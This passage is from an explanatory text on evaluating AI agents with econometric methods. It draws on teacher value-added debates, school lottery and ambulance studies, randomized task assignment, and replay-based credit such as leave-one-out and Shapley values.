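The reply by Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017), also titled *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, rejects both the placebo test and the use of zeros for missing scores. Teachers in the same school tend to be similar, with a correlation of about 0.2 between their scores. When a weak teacher leaves, the replacement will probably be weak too, so giving the replacement a score of zero predicts too large an improvement, even if every known score is right. In a simulation with no forecast bias and a fifth of the scores missing, filling in zeros produced a $\lambda$ of 0.93. Filling in zeros lowered $\lambda$ by 0.10 in the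 New York data, so this problem could explain most of that drop, though perhaps not all.

Chetty and colleagues prefer to use only grades where every teacher has a score. In these grades $\lambda$ was 0.99 in New York, 1.08 in North Carolina and 0.97 in Los Angeles. Rothstein considers such estimates imprecise because their standard errors are above 0.04. In New York they also cover only 30% of the grades.

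Chetty and colleagues argue that the placebo test can fail without any sorting, as in their honours track example. An unusually favourable test one year raises both the pupils' earlier results and the scores of the teachers then at the school. If one of those teachers leaves just as the next cohort moves up, both fall together.

When Chetty and colleagues excluded teachers who had taught the same pupils the year before, the placebo coefficient in New York fell from 0.171 to a statistically insignificant 0.052, and the estimate of forecast bias did not change significantly. But in North Carolina, Rothstein also ran a placebo test on pupils' background characteristics, such as ethnicity and eligibility for free lunches, which an unusual test can't affect. These also changed slightly with the staff (a coefficient of 0.035). The relationship disappeared when Rothstein restored the missing classes,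 which is good evidence that leaving them out caused some of the problem in North Carolina. Chetty and colleagues found no such relationship with parents' characteristics in New York.

The two sides disagree less about the size of the forecast bias than about the method. Chetty and colleagues point out that even the estimate of 0.86 means 86% of the predicted differences between teachers are real. A forecast bias of 14% makes the expected gain from choosing teachers by score 14% smaller, which they consider unimportant in deciding whether to use the scores at all.

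Rothstein is more concerned about unfairness to individual teachers, which turnover can't measure. If $b$ is the lasting error in a teacher's score and $\mu$ is the teacher's true effect, then

$$\lambda=\frac{\text{Var}(\mu)+\text{Cov}(\mu,b)}{\text{Var}(\mu)+\text{Var}(b)+2\,\text{Cov}(\mu,b)}$$

The turnover test estimates $\lambda$ but not the covariance between the errors and the true effects. If $\lambda$ is 0.85 and the two are uncorrelated, the variance of the errors is a little under a fifth of the variance of the true effects. If their correlation is −0.3, as one study of North Carolina estimated, the ratio is about a third. Chetty and colleagues agree that their design can't estimate the covariance and want future studies to measure the errors directly.

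### School lotteries

Boston assigns most places in its middle schools by computer. Families rank schools, and some pupils have priority, such as those with a sibling already at the school. Random numbers decide between pupils with the same priority, and charter schools with too many applicants hold their own lotteries. Among similar applicants to the same school, luck therefore determines who gets an offer.

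In *Leveraging Lotteries for School Value-Added*, Angrist, Hull and colleagues (2017) used these offers to test schools' value-added scores. Not everyone who wins an offer accepts it, so they compared the observed effect of an offer with the effect predicted from the scores. For example, if an offer raises the chance of attending a school by 50 percentage points, and the school's score is 0.2 standard deviations above those of the schools that lottery losers attend, an offer should raise test results by 0.1 standard deviations.

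On average, offers raised results by 86% of the amount the scores predicted, and the shortfall was only borderline significant (p = 0.07). Much of the scores' predictive power came from charter schools, since the figure was 55% without the charter lotteries.

Angrist and colleagues also tested whether the predictions were right for each lottery. Scores with no forecast bias can still be wrong individually. The Boston scores failed this stricter test (p < 0.001). Scores based on pupils' growth also failed it, although their average prediction was close, at 95%, and they would have passed a test of forecast bias alone.

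The biased scores were still useful. In a simulation based on the Boston estimates, replacing the lowest-scoring school with an average one raised the affected pupils' results by 0.24 standard deviations. Choosing the school by its true value-added would have raised them by 0.37.

Lotteries can also improve the scores, because analysts can combine the two kinds of estimate, as they can combine logged and randomly assigned tasks. Only 28 of the 51 schools had usable lotteries, but the size of the errors there also helps to correct the scores of the other schools. In a simple version of this method, where sorting errors are unrelated to true contributions and the ordinary scores contain no noise, the best estimate is

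$$\hat\mu_j=\frac{S_j/\sigma_b^2+L_j/s_L^2}{1/\sigma_\mu^2+1/\sigma_b^2+1/s_L^2}$$

where $S_j$ is the ordinary score, $L_j$ is the lottery estimate, $\sigma_\mu$ and $\sigma_b$ are the standard deviations of true contributions and of sorting errors, and $s_L$ is the standard error of the lottery estimate. The terms with $s_L$ drop out if there is no lottery.

The same formula could work for agents. Suppose an agent has a score of +6 points, true contributions have a standard deviation of 5 and sorting errors have a standard deviation of 3. Without a natural experiment, the best estimate is +4.4. If an outage gives a separate estimate of +1 with a standard error of 4, the best estimate falls to +3.4.

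Angrist and colleagues' full model also allows sorting errors to be related to true contributions. The combined estimates had a 30% lower mean squared error than ordinary scores, and using them to choose which school to replace raised the simulated gain from 0.24 to about 0.32.

*Credible School Value-Added with Undersubscribed School Lotteries* (Angrist, Hull and colleagues, 2024) later extended the approach to Denver and New York. The study adjusted for each pupil's probability of assignment to each school, which is the share of times the pupil would get that school if the district reran its algorithm many times with new random numbers. Adjusting for families' full lists of preferences would be impractical, because there are nearly as many combinations of preferences and priorities as pupils. The probabilities summarize how those preferences and priorities affect assignment.

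The method produces a score for every school, including those where no applicant's place depended on luck. To do this, it must assume that, among pupils with similar probabilities and earlier results, those who turn down an offer are as able as those who accept. Angrist and colleagues used the random offers to test the scores and found no significant bias in either city. The method worked even for New York high schools' effects on the SAT, a college admissions test very different from the earlier tests used for adjustment.

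Such corrections can change the conclusions people draw from school ratings. In both cities, schools with more white pupils tend to have higher ratings. In *Race and the Mismeasure of School Quality*, Angrist, Hull and colleagues attribute this pattern to selection bias and find that schools' value-added is essentially unrelated to their share of white pupils.

### Ambulances

Doctors may refer the sickest patients to the best hospitals, which makes those hospitals look worse, just as the severe bugs made agent D look worse than agent C. But the ambulance crew often decides where to take emergency patients.

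*Evaluating Measures of Hospital Quality* (Doyle, Graves and Gruber, 2019) uses the fact that several ambulance companies often serve the same area. Some dispatchers rotate between companies or send the nearest vehicle, and a neighbouring company may step in when the local one is busy. Which company comes should therefore have little to do with how ill the patient is, but it does affect which hospital the patient goes to. In an earlier New York study of patients living in the same postal code as a public hospital, fire department ambulances took 64% of their patients to that hospital, and private non-profit ambulances took 29% of theirs.

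For each patient, Doyle and colleagues calculated the average quality score of the hospitals where the patient's ambulance company took its other patients. They then compared patients from the same postal code with the same diagnosis. Going to a high-scoring hospital instead of a low-scoring one improved outcomes by 10% to 15%. According to the MIT Sloan Health Systems Initiative, the best predictor was a hospital's mortality rate over the previous three years, the measure most like a value-added score.

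The comparison assumes that the ambulance company affects patients only through the choice of hospital. Crews may also differ in the care they give on the way, so Doyle and colleagues adjusted for the distance travelled and whether the crew could provide advanced life support. Their result applies to emergencies where the company affected which hospital the patient went to. The conditions they studied account for about a quarter of hospital admissions under Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people.

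The evidence that measures of how hospitals work predict patients' outcomes is less consistent than the evidence for past mortality. *Do High-Cost Hospitals Deliver Better Care?*, an earlier ambulance study, found that indicators of "appropriate care" for heart attacks were generally unrelated to patients' outcomes. Doyle and colleagues used a broader set of measures and found that hospitals with higher scores had lower long-term mortality. A company that scores agents on their process, such as whether they run tests before submitting code, should check that the score predicts outcomes.

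Hull (2018), in *Estimating Hospital Quality with Quasi-experimental Data*, used ambulance evidence to construct new scores, going beyond tests of existing ones. The method allows for hospitals being better for some patients than for others, and for patients going to the hospital that suits them. Routers similarly try to send each task to the agent that suits it.

The closest parallel to an agent outage is a hospital closure. *Are Hospital Quality Indicators Causal?* (Chandra, Dalton and Staiger, 2023) uses closures to test hospital quality scores. If the scores are right, patients who lose a high-quality hospital should have worse outcomes afterwards.

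### Testing an agent's score

None of the field studies of coding agents described earlier used a natural experiment to check an agent's score, but the turnover test carries over easily. Suppose an agent with a score of +6 points does 40% of a company's tasks. The company loses access to it, and an agent with a score of −4 takes over its share. The company's overall success rate should change by

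$$0.4\times(-4-6)=-4 \text{ points}$$

If it falls by 3 points instead, only three quarters of the predicted difference was real, so forecast bias is 25%.

The calculation uses the success rate on all the company's tasks, including those done by other agents, because users may respond to the switch by giving the new agent easier work. Comparing only the two agents' own tasks would then reintroduce bias from non-random assignment. If other agents' shares of the tasks also change, the prediction should include those changes.

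The scores should come from weeks outside the comparison, when the agents were running the same versions, and they should be shrunken. If the unshrunken scores have a reliability of 0.75, noise will make the actual change 25% smaller than predicted, even without sorting bias.

Something else may have lowered the success rate at the same time as the switch. If another team kept all its agents and its success rate still fell by 1 point, the switch probably explains only 2 of the 3 points, which would make forecast bias 50%. Engineers may also check the replacement's work more carefully, which would hide part of the fall.

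One switch is rarely enough to estimate forecast bias precisely. With 10,000 tasks before the switch and 10,000 after, at a success rate of around 70%, the 95% interval for the bias in this example runs from −7% to 57%. With 1,000 tasks on each side, it runs from −75% to 125%, which is too wide to be useful. These intervals account only for chance variation in individual tasks. If success rates also vary between periods for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, reducing that error requires more switches, not just more tasks. With this variation included, 25 similar switches with 10,000 tasks on each side would give an interval of about 10% to 40%.

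The dispute over missing teachers is also relevant, because the replacement will often be a new agent with no score. Suppose the analyst gives it a score of zero, which predicts a fall of 2.4 points (40% of 6). If new agents are usually better than average and this one's true contribution is +3, the success rate will fall by only 1.2 points. The analyst would conclude that forecast bias is 50%, even though the old agent's score was exactly right. It's safer to use only switches where both agents have a record.

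### Where to find natural experiments

Several ordinary events change which agent does a task, and each one requires a different assumption.

| Event | What varies | What must be true | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage with a fallback model | Who does the tasks that arrive during the outage | Outages are unrelated to task difficulty | Heavy use causes the outage, and busy hours bring different tasks |
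| Rate limit with overflow | Who does the tasks that arrive after the limit | Tasks just before and just after the limit are similar | Users save their allowance for hard tasks |
| New default model | Who works for users who keep the default | Nothing else changes on that date | The vendor updates the scaffold in the same release |
| Staged rollout | Which customers have the new version | Early and late customers would otherwise have had the same trend | The vendor starts with its most enthusiastic customers |
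| Arbitrary tie-breaking | Which of two equally rated agents gets a task | The tie-break is unrelated to the task | The router picks the less busy agent, which depends on the time of day |

During an outage of the main agent, users may hold back their hardest tasks until it returns. Suppose 70% of tasks are ordinary and 30% are hard. The main agent solves 80% of ordinary tasks and 50% of hard ones, or 71% overall. The fallback agent is 6 points worse on both kinds, but during the outage users give it only the ordinary tasks. It solves 74% of them, so it looks 3 points better than the main agent.

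The analyst can avoid this mistake by counting every task that arrived during the outage, including those that waited. The success rate on all of these is 66.8%, which is 4.2 points below normal. Since the fallback did only 70% of them, its effect is

$$\frac{66.8-71}{0.7}=-6 \text{ points}$$

Economists call this an instrumental-variables estimate. The same method can also estimate the effects of schools, using lottery offers, and of hospitals, using which ambulance company responds. The estimate here assumes that waiting doesn't affect whether the main agent succeeds. A sudden outage is better than a gradual one, in which the main agent's work may deteriorate for hours before the fallback takes over.

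Rate limits can move tasks from one agent to another. The analyst should leave out the task that reaches the limit, because a long task is more likely than a short one to be running when an allowance runs out. A limit that many customers share is more useful than a personal one, because when other customers' demand pushes a company's tasks to a second agent, the company's users have little control over which tasks move. The analyst should compare the moved tasks with others from the same hours on quieter days.

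When a new model becomes the default, only some tasks move to it, because many users choose a model themselves. Suppose the new model's share of tasks rises from 10% to 60% and the overall success rate rises from 70% to 72%. The new model's success rate is then 4 points higher (2 points divided by 0.5) on the tasks that moved because of the default. This estimate may not hold for users who always choose their own model, since their tasks may be harder. A launch can also attract new users or lead existing users to try more ambitious tasks. Comparing only tickets that were opened before the announcement and randomly ordered in the queue would avoid both problems.

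Suppose that in a staged rollout, the first customers to get an update go from a 60% success rate to 67%, while customers still waiting for it go from 64% to 66%. The waiting customers' 2-point rise estimates what would have happened without the update, so the update's estimated effect is 5 points. The analyst should check that the two groups had similar trends in earlier weeks. The analysis should also include abandoned rollouts, because if a vendor stops whenever early results are poor, too many of the completed rollouts will have had a lucky start. If the vendor chooses the order of customers at random, the rollout is a true experiment.

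**Tie-breaking** is the closest equivalent to a school lottery. If a router rates two agents equally and chooses between them using the last digit of the task's ID number, the choice is almost certainly unrelated to the task's difficulty. The analyst can also rerun the router's rule with different tie-breaks to calculate each task's assignment probability, as Angrist and colleagues did for pupils. Breaking ties alphabetically doesn't help, because the same agent wins every tie.

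Even a router with a fixed threshold allows a similar comparison. If a router sends every task with a difficulty rating above 7 to a large model, a task rated 7.1 goes to that model and a task rated 6.9 does not, though the two are probably almost equally hard. Comparing the outcomes of such tasks shows the large model's contribution near the threshold, but not on much easier or harder work. The comparison fails if users learn to word their requests so that they score just over 7. An unusually large number of tasks just above the threshold would be a warning sign.

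## Random assignment

A company can assign some tasks at random to check whether an agent's score is right, without waiting for an outage. Economists have tested teachers' value-added scores this way, and their experiments also show how much can go wrong after random assignment.

### Drawing lots for classrooms

Kane and Staiger (2008), in *Estimating Teacher Impacts on Student Achievement*, ran a random-assignment experiment in Los Angeles elementary schools. Each principal drew up class lists for two teachers of the same grade, on the condition that the principal would be equally satisfied if the teachers swapped classes. The district then decided at random whether to swap them. The analysis covers 78 pairs of classrooms with 3,194 pupils. Principals withdrew another 19 pairs on the day of the draw, but probably not because of its result, since the draw had swapped 10 of those pairs and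 left 9 unchanged.

The researchers had scored the teachers using data from four earlier years, when schools assigned pupils in the usual way. They then estimated $\lambda$, the share of the predicted difference between two teachers that appeared after the random draw.

| What the scores adjusted for | $\lambda$, mathematics | $\lambda$, English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Prior test scores, other characteristics of pupils and classmates | 0.85 | 0.99 |
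| A fixed ability for each pupil | 1.86 | 2.14 |

Unadjusted scores predicted differences about twice as large as the real ones. Models that gave each pupil a fixed ability predicted differences that were too small, probably because schools respond to each year's results, as they seemed to in North Carolina. When the model adjusted for prior test scores, $\lambda$ was not significantly different from 1. It should have been slightly below 1 even without bias, because 15% of pupils changed teachers during the year. But the 95% interval for mathematics runs from 0.50 to 1.20, so sorting could still explain up to half of the predicted differences.

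The much larger Measures of Effective Teaching project, reported in *Have We Identified Effective Teachers?* (Kane, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2013), randomly assigned classes to 1,181 teachers in six US school districts. Each teacher's score combined value-added with classroom observations and pupil surveys. The project estimated $\lambda$ at 0.955 (95% interval 0.71 to 1.20), with separate estimates of 1.04 for mathematics and 0.70 for English. Without shrinkage, $\lambda$ fell to 0.43, meaning that the scores predicted differences more than twice as large as those observed.

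Many schools did not keep to the random assignment. The share of pupils who stayed with their assigned teacher ranged from 27% in Memphis to 66% in Dallas. Kane and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but Rothstein and Mathis (2013), in *Review of Two Culminating Reports from the MET Project*, argue that the correction can't reveal bias for the pupils who changed teachers. These may be the pupils for whom the choice of teacher matters most. Teachers who specialize in unusual classes also seem to have been underrepresented, and their scores are the most open to bias. The interval for English (0.28 to 1.11) is too wide to tell whether the low estimate reflects bias or chance.

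A third experiment, reported in *An Evaluation of Bias in Three Measures of Teacher Quality* (Bacher-Hicks, Chin and colleagues, 2017), had only 66 teachers but better compliance, with 71% of pupils staying in their assigned class. It estimated $\lambda$ at 0.85 for mathematics. Weighting the three experiments' mathematics estimates by their precision gives an average of about 0.95, with an interval of 0.75 to 1.14. The experiments therefore make a very large forecast bias in mathematics scores unlikely, but they are consistent with a bias of 20%.

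All three compared teachers within the same school. Bacher-Hicks and colleagues cite one experiment, by Glazerman and Protik, that moved teachers between schools. It found no significant bias for elementary teachers and was too imprecise to settle the question for middle schools. The results may not extend to other outcomes either. *Validating Teacher Effects on Students' Attitudes and Behaviors* (Blazar, 2018) found that some teachers' scores for these attitudes and behaviors remained substantially biased. Similarly, an experiment that supports an agent's score for closing tickets provides little evidence about its score for customer satisfaction.

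### A lottery for tasks

With AI agents, a program can make the random choice each time a task arrives. Suppose a company's router would send every easy task to agent A and every hard one to agent B. The company lets the router decide 90% of the time and picks one of the two agents with equal probability the other 10%. An easy task then has a 95% chance of going to A (90% from the router and half of the remaining 10%) and a 5% chance of going to B. For a hard task, the chances are reversed.

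With 10,000 tasks, half of them easy, and the success rates from the earlier example, the log would look like this on average:

| | Done by A | Solved by A | Done by B | Solved by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4,750 | 90% | 250 | 95% |
| Hard | 250 | 40% | 4,750 | 50% |
| All, unweighted | 5,000 | 87.5% | 5,000 | 52.3% |
| All, weighted | | 65% | | 72.5% |

With the earlier weighting formula for router logs, each hard task A did counts 20 times (1/0.05), and each easy task counts 1.05 times. The weighting turns A's raw lead of 35 points into a deficit of 7.5 points, the correct figure for an even mix of tasks.

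With a lottery, the company sets the assignment probabilities, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate them. The router or user can still rely on information that never reaches the log, such as a worrying crash report, because the draw gives each agent a known chance of getting the task. But the log has to record each agent's probability at the moment of the draw. If users choose the agents, it must also record which agent the user asked for when the draw assigned a different one. Nobody can reliably reconstruct these details after the router has changed.

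The choice of formula affects precision. In this example, comparing only the 1,000 tasks assigned by lot gives a standard error of 2.9 points for the difference between A and B. Using all 10,000 tasks with the weighting formula raises it to 3.8 points, because the few tasks with a weight of 20 dominate the result. Dividing each agent's weighted successes by the sum of its weights, instead of by the number of tasks, reduces the standard error to 2.1 points.

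### What it costs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$ between two agents at the usual 5% significance threshold, each agent needs about

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

tasks assigned by lot, where $p$ is the typical success rate. For a 5-point difference around 70%, that is about 1,300 tasks per agent. If only 10% of tasks go through the lottery, the company has to process about 26,000 to get the 2,600 it needs.

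| Difference to detect | Lottery tasks per agent | All tasks, with 10% by lot | All tasks, with 50% by lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 330 | 6,600 | 1,300 |
| 5 points | 1,300 | 26,000 | 5,300 |
| 2 points | 8,200 | 165,000 | 33,000 |

With ten agents in the lottery, getting 1,300 tasks for each would take 130,000 tasks at a 10% share.

With random assignment, adjusting for task difficulty isn't needed to avoid bias, but a good baseline measure of difficulty still removes noise and so reduces the number of tasks needed. If the measure explains 30% of the variation in outcomes, the number falls from 1,300 tasks per agent to about 920. The gain was larger in the Measures of Effective Teaching data, where adjusting for pupils' prior scores and background cut the standard error of $\lambda$ from 0.26 to 0.12. Without the adjustment, the experiment would have needed more than four times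 as many pupils for the same precision.

The lottery also reduces the number of successes, because it sometimes replaces the router's choice with a worse one. In the example, the router's choices succeed 70% of the time and random ones 68.75%, so randomizing 1,000 of 10,000 tasks loses 12 or 13 successes. That is a small loss if the result corrects a ranking that was wrong by 40 points. The loss would be much larger if one agent failed at most of the tasks the router normally assigned to other agents.

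### Tasks that never reach the draw

Experiments by METR show that random assignment can still give a misleading result. Open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. METR (2026) reports that in the first study, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer).

A later study began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less time with AI (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

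METR considers the later estimates unreliable, mainly because developers chose whether to take part and which tasks to submit before the tasks were randomly assigned. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had withheld some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Other developers declined to take part, some because they didn't want to give up AI for half of their work. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably reduced participation further. METR infers that the study missed the people and tasks that AI helps most, so the true speed-up is probably larger than the estimates.

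Suppose AI reduces the time needed by 10% for 70% of the work and by 50% for the other 30%. The average saving is 22%. If developers withhold every task with the 50% saving, the experiment will find a saving of 10%. That is correct for the tasks they submitted, but adding more tasks of the same sort would not bring the result closer to 22%.

If users can keep tickets out of a lottery between two agents, the results could be biased in favour of either one. For example, users who trust agent A with the worst bugs may keep those bugs out of the lottery, which hides A's advantage if A is better at fixing them. A company can avoid this by entering every ticket automatically when it arrives, before anyone chooses an agent. If it must allow exceptions, it should log them so that an analyst can see how many there were and whether they were harder than the other tickets.

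METR is considering assigning each developer to use AI for all of their tasks or none, so that developers would have no reason to withhold particular tasks. But more developers would probably refuse to take part, and the comparison would be less precise because it would depend on differences between people.

People can also undo the balance after the draw by not finishing some tasks. Some developers in the later study were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If users similarly abandon hard tickets when the draw picks an agent they dislike, that agent's completed tickets will be easier on average than the ones it was assigned. The analyst should count every ticket that entered the draw, including the abandoned ones.

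### Users who overrule the draw

Users may also move a task to a different agent after the lottery. Suppose the lottery gives 1,000 tasks each to agents M and N, and 30% of each agent's tasks are hard. M solves 80% of ordinary tasks and 40% of hard ones. N solves 5 percentage points more of each kind, but users don't trust it yet, so they move all its hard tasks to M.

| Comparison | M | N | Difference |
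|---|---|---|---|
| By the agent that did the task | 61.5% | 85% | 23.5 points |
| By the agent that the lottery picked | 68% | 71.5% | 3.5 points |

Comparing the agents by the tasks they actually did brings back the sorting that the lottery was meant to remove. A comparison by lottery assignment is fair, but it understates N's contribution because M did 30% of the tasks in N's group. As in the outage example, the correction is to divide the 3.5-point difference by 0.7, the share that N did, which gives 5 points. Kane and colleagues used the same instrumental-variables method. In their data, pupils assigned to a teacher with a score one unit higher ended up with a teacher whose score was only 0.29 units higher on average.

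Dividing by a small number also magnifies the noise. The number of tasks the experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the share of assigned tasks that N does. If N does 70% of them, the experiment needs about twice as many tasks as it would if N did them all. At 29%, it needs almost twelve times as many. Kane and colleagues recovered some precision by letting the correction differ between schools, which gave more weight to schools that had followed the random assignment more closely.

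The corrected figure of 5 points applies only to tasks that stayed with the agent the lottery assigned. N did no hard tasks, so the figure would be the same even if N were worse than M at them. Rothstein and Mathis's objection therefore applies here too, and the remedy is to persuade users to leave at least some hard tasks with N.

### Agents that share code or queues

Comparing $Y_i(A)$ with $Y_i(B)$ assumes that a task's outcome depends only on which agent does that task. This assumption can fail in a classroom because pupils affect each other, so Kane and colleagues checked whether pupils assigned to better teachers also had different classmates. They found no significant relationship.

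Even when tasks are randomly assigned, shared code is likely to distort comparisons between agents. Suppose agent A leaves behind confusing code that makes later tasks in the same repository harder for every agent. If A did all the work, this would lower the success rate by 6 points. If a lottery split the tasks evenly between A and another agent, it would lower both agents' rates by 3 points, so the difference between them wouldn't show the harm. If a company then gave A all the tasks because the lottery found no difference, its success rate would fall by another 3 points.

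Shared queues can cause the same problem. An agent that runs long test suites may delay the other agent's tasks, and one that opens many poor pull requests may use up the reviewers' patience. If the agents share notes, the one that takes better notes will help the other.

The usual solution is to randomly assign larger units, such as whole repositories, so that an agent's effects on later tasks show up in its own results. But tasks in the same repository tend to have similar outcomes, which increases the number of tasks required. If the correlation between them is 0.1 and each repository contributes 50 tasks, that number rises by a factor of $1+49\times0.1=5.9$. An experiment that needed 1,300 tasks per agent would then need about 7,700, from roughly 150 repositories per agent.

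Alternating the agents by week, in random order, requires fewer repositories because each one is used with both agents. This works for queues if they clear between weeks, perhaps with a day left out of the analysis after each switch, but not for confusing code, which stays in the repository after the agent's week ends. Random assignment of repositories also doesn't show how two agents work as teammates. Measuring that requires rotating the agents through different teams.

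### Routers that learn as they go

Many routers change their choices in response to results. Even if such a router assigns tasks at random at first, an agent's plain average is biased, because the amount of data on the agent depends on its early luck.

Suppose an agent solves 70% of tasks in the long run. A router tries it on ten tasks and gives it 90 more only if it solves at least seven. The agent has a 35% chance of falling short, in which case it gets no more tasks to raise its recorded success rate, which averages 54%. Otherwise it gets the further tasks, and its rate averages 71%. Over many repetitions, the plain average of these rates is 65%, 5 points too low. This error would occur even if every task were equally hard.

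Weighting can remove the bias if every task still has some chance of going to the agent. If the router stops sending it tasks altogether, there are no later results to weight. Suppose that after a poor start, each of the next 90 tasks has a 10% chance of going to the agent. The agent then does about nine of them, and each counts ten times. The weighted rate after a poor start averages 68.4%, and the average over all repetitions is exactly 70%.

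Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, develop this approach for platforms where people compare the answers of two models. Such platforms often favour close contests, new models or popular ones. If the statistical model behind a ranking is only approximately right, ignoring these unequal probabilities can produce the wrong ranking even with unlimited data. Their method weights each human judgment by its inverse probability, then adds predictions from a language model acting as a judge. Simplified to one agent's success rate, the estimate is

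$$\hat V_j=\frac{\lambda_J}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_j(\tilde X_i)+\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t\text{ done by }j}\frac{Y_t-\lambda_J f_j(X_t)}{p_{jt}}$$

where $f_j$ is the judge's prediction for agent $j$, the $\tilde X_i$ are $N$ tasks without human ratings, and $p_{jt}$ is the agent's chance of getting task $t$ out of the $T$ in the log. The weight $\lambda_J$ sets how much the judge counts. If $\lambda_J$ is 1, the judge predicts an 80% success rate, and the weighted human ratings show that it is 8 points too generous, the estimate is 72%.

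The human ratings are essential because random assignment doesn't remove a judge's bias, such as the bias toward long responses that Frauen and colleagues give as an example. Without unbiased human ratings, judging more examples makes the estimate more precise but no less biased.

A good judge reduces the amount of random sampling needed. In simulations, the method of Sargent and colleagues cut evaluation costs by up to 53%. They also prove that if human judgments are noisy and random sampling fades to zero, precision improves more slowly than usual as data accumulate, though the estimate may still approach the truth. They recommend combining a sampling rule that keeps costs low with a guaranteed minimum probability for each comparison. The 10% lottery between A and B provides such a minimum, since it gives each agent at least a 5% chance of every task.

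### Tasks that cannot go by lot

Some tasks are too risky to assign at random, such as changing a hospital's dosing software or repairing a payment system during an outage. The teacher experiments had similar cases. In Denver, some groups included both teachers who were certified to teach Spanish-speaking pupils and teachers who weren't. These groups could not comply with the random assignment because it could have left those pupils without a teacher who spoke their language. Bacher-Hicks and colleagues instead let schools place such pupils first and assigned the others at random. They left the pupils placed by schools, about 7% of the total, out of the analysis.

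A company should likewise decide which tasks to exempt before the draw, using a written rule. If engineers can exempt a task after seeing which agent it got, they will probably do so more often for an agent they distrust. The principals' condition in Los Angeles also suits agents. A task enters the lottery only if the person responsible for it would accept any of the agents in the lottery. For a risky task, the lottery might include only two of ten agents, with a person checking the work before it takes effect.

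The result then covers only the tasks in the lottery. Suppose B leads by 5 points on the 90% of tasks that the company randomizes. If its lead on the exempt 10% could be from −20 to +20 points, its overall lead is between 2.5 and 6.5 points. That may be enough to choose a general supplier, but it doesn't help the company decide which agent should handle the exempt tasks.

To judge the agents on tasks exempt from randomization, the company can compare them on the riskiest tasks it does randomize. If agent B's lead shrinks from 8 points on routine changes to 2 on moderately risky ones, B is a doubtful choice for the dosing software. Extending that trend to the exempt tasks is still a guess, because they may differ in kind as well as in risk. Accidental randomness, such as an outage that changes which agent gets a task, sometimes provides direct evidence. The company can also have both agents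 work on copies of the task, where a mistake harms nobody.

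## Re-running tasks with an agent replaced or removed

When two agents work on copies of the same task, a company sees two outcomes instead of the one in an ordinary log. Replay goes further by restoring a recorded task to a chosen moment, changing what one agent does there, and running the rest of the workflow to the end.

When a planner, an executor and a checker have worked on a bug and the tests fail, an engineer can check whether another planner would have done better. The engineer restores the code, messages and any stored notes to their state just before the original plan. The new planner writes its own plan, the executor and checker respond to it, and the tests run again. Results vary between runs, so the engineer repeats this many times with each planner. If 15 of 20 runs succeed with the new planner and 12 of 20 with the original, the new planner improves the success rate on this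 bug by an estimated 15 percentage points, with a standard error of about 15 points. With an error that large, the engineer needs more runs or, preferably, more bugs to tell which planner is better.

Rerunning the original agent is essential when engineers replay only failures. Suppose agent A has a 90% chance of solving each task in one half of its workload and a 50% chance of solving each task in the other half. An engineer gives A's failures to B, an agent that is exactly as good on every task. B solves 57% of them and looks better than A, but A would also have solved 57% of them on a second attempt.

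### What has to be restored

A method that takes less compute is to join A's log up to some step with B's actions from its own log of the same task. Gonuguntla (2026) tested this shortcut in *The Replay Gap*, using a small and a larger Qwen3 model on SWE-bench Verified. Gonuguntla stopped runs 30% or 70% of the way through, rebuilt the environment by repeating the recorded commands, and let either the same model or the other one continue.

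After an early switch, the new model's next action differed from the recorded one in about three quarters of runs. When the same model continued, the next action differed in 35% of runs for the small model and 6% for the larger one. Joining logs therefore produces a run that would almost never have happened. It also gave the wrong outcome in all five cases where either the joined log or the real run showed a success. There were only five such cases because these models solved at most 3% of the tasks.

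Even a true replay can diverge from the original run if the saved state is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. The restored copies matched the saved states exactly, yet they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the tool failure rate was 5%, and in 20 when it was 20%. The saved states left out the current position in the computer's sequence of random numbers, so different tool calls failed. Restoring that position removed every divergence. The copies all agreed with one another, so only a comparison with the original run could reveal the problem.

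The final grade was the same in every case, and estimating an average contribution only requires random events drawn from the same distribution, not identical ones. But an engineer should still check how often an unchanged replay gives the original result. The model can also make replays differ. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, found that sending a model its own transcript as a new prompt doesn't reliably restore its internal state. At points where the model was close to choosing a different word, two exact replays disagreed about the credit for that choice in 9% to 23% of cases, and re-sending the transcript added another 14 to 28 percentage points of disagreement.

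According to *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), replay is unbiased if the system has recorded and can restore everything that affects what happens next, including tool results, memory and routing decisions. It is also unbiased, though noisier, if a random component is instead redrawn from the same distribution. Replay may be biased if something that affects what happens next, such as the contents of a live website, is neither recorded nor redrawn.

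### Leave-one-out and Shapley credit

Replay can also remove an agent. Let $v(S)$ be the success rate when only the agents in the set $S$ take part, and let $N$ be the full team. An agent's leave-one-out credit is the loss from removing it alone:

$$\text{LOO}_i=v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})$$

Suppose a workflow has two checkers. Either one alone raises the success rate from 0% to 90%, and both together also reach 90%. Removing one leaves the rate at 90%, so each has a leave-one-out credit of 0.

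Shapley credit, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, adds the agents one at a time and averages each agent's effect over every possible order. Whichever checker comes first adds 90 points and the other adds nothing, so each averages 45. For a team of $n$ agents, the formula is

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{r}\Big(v(P_r^{+i})-v(P_r)\Big)$$

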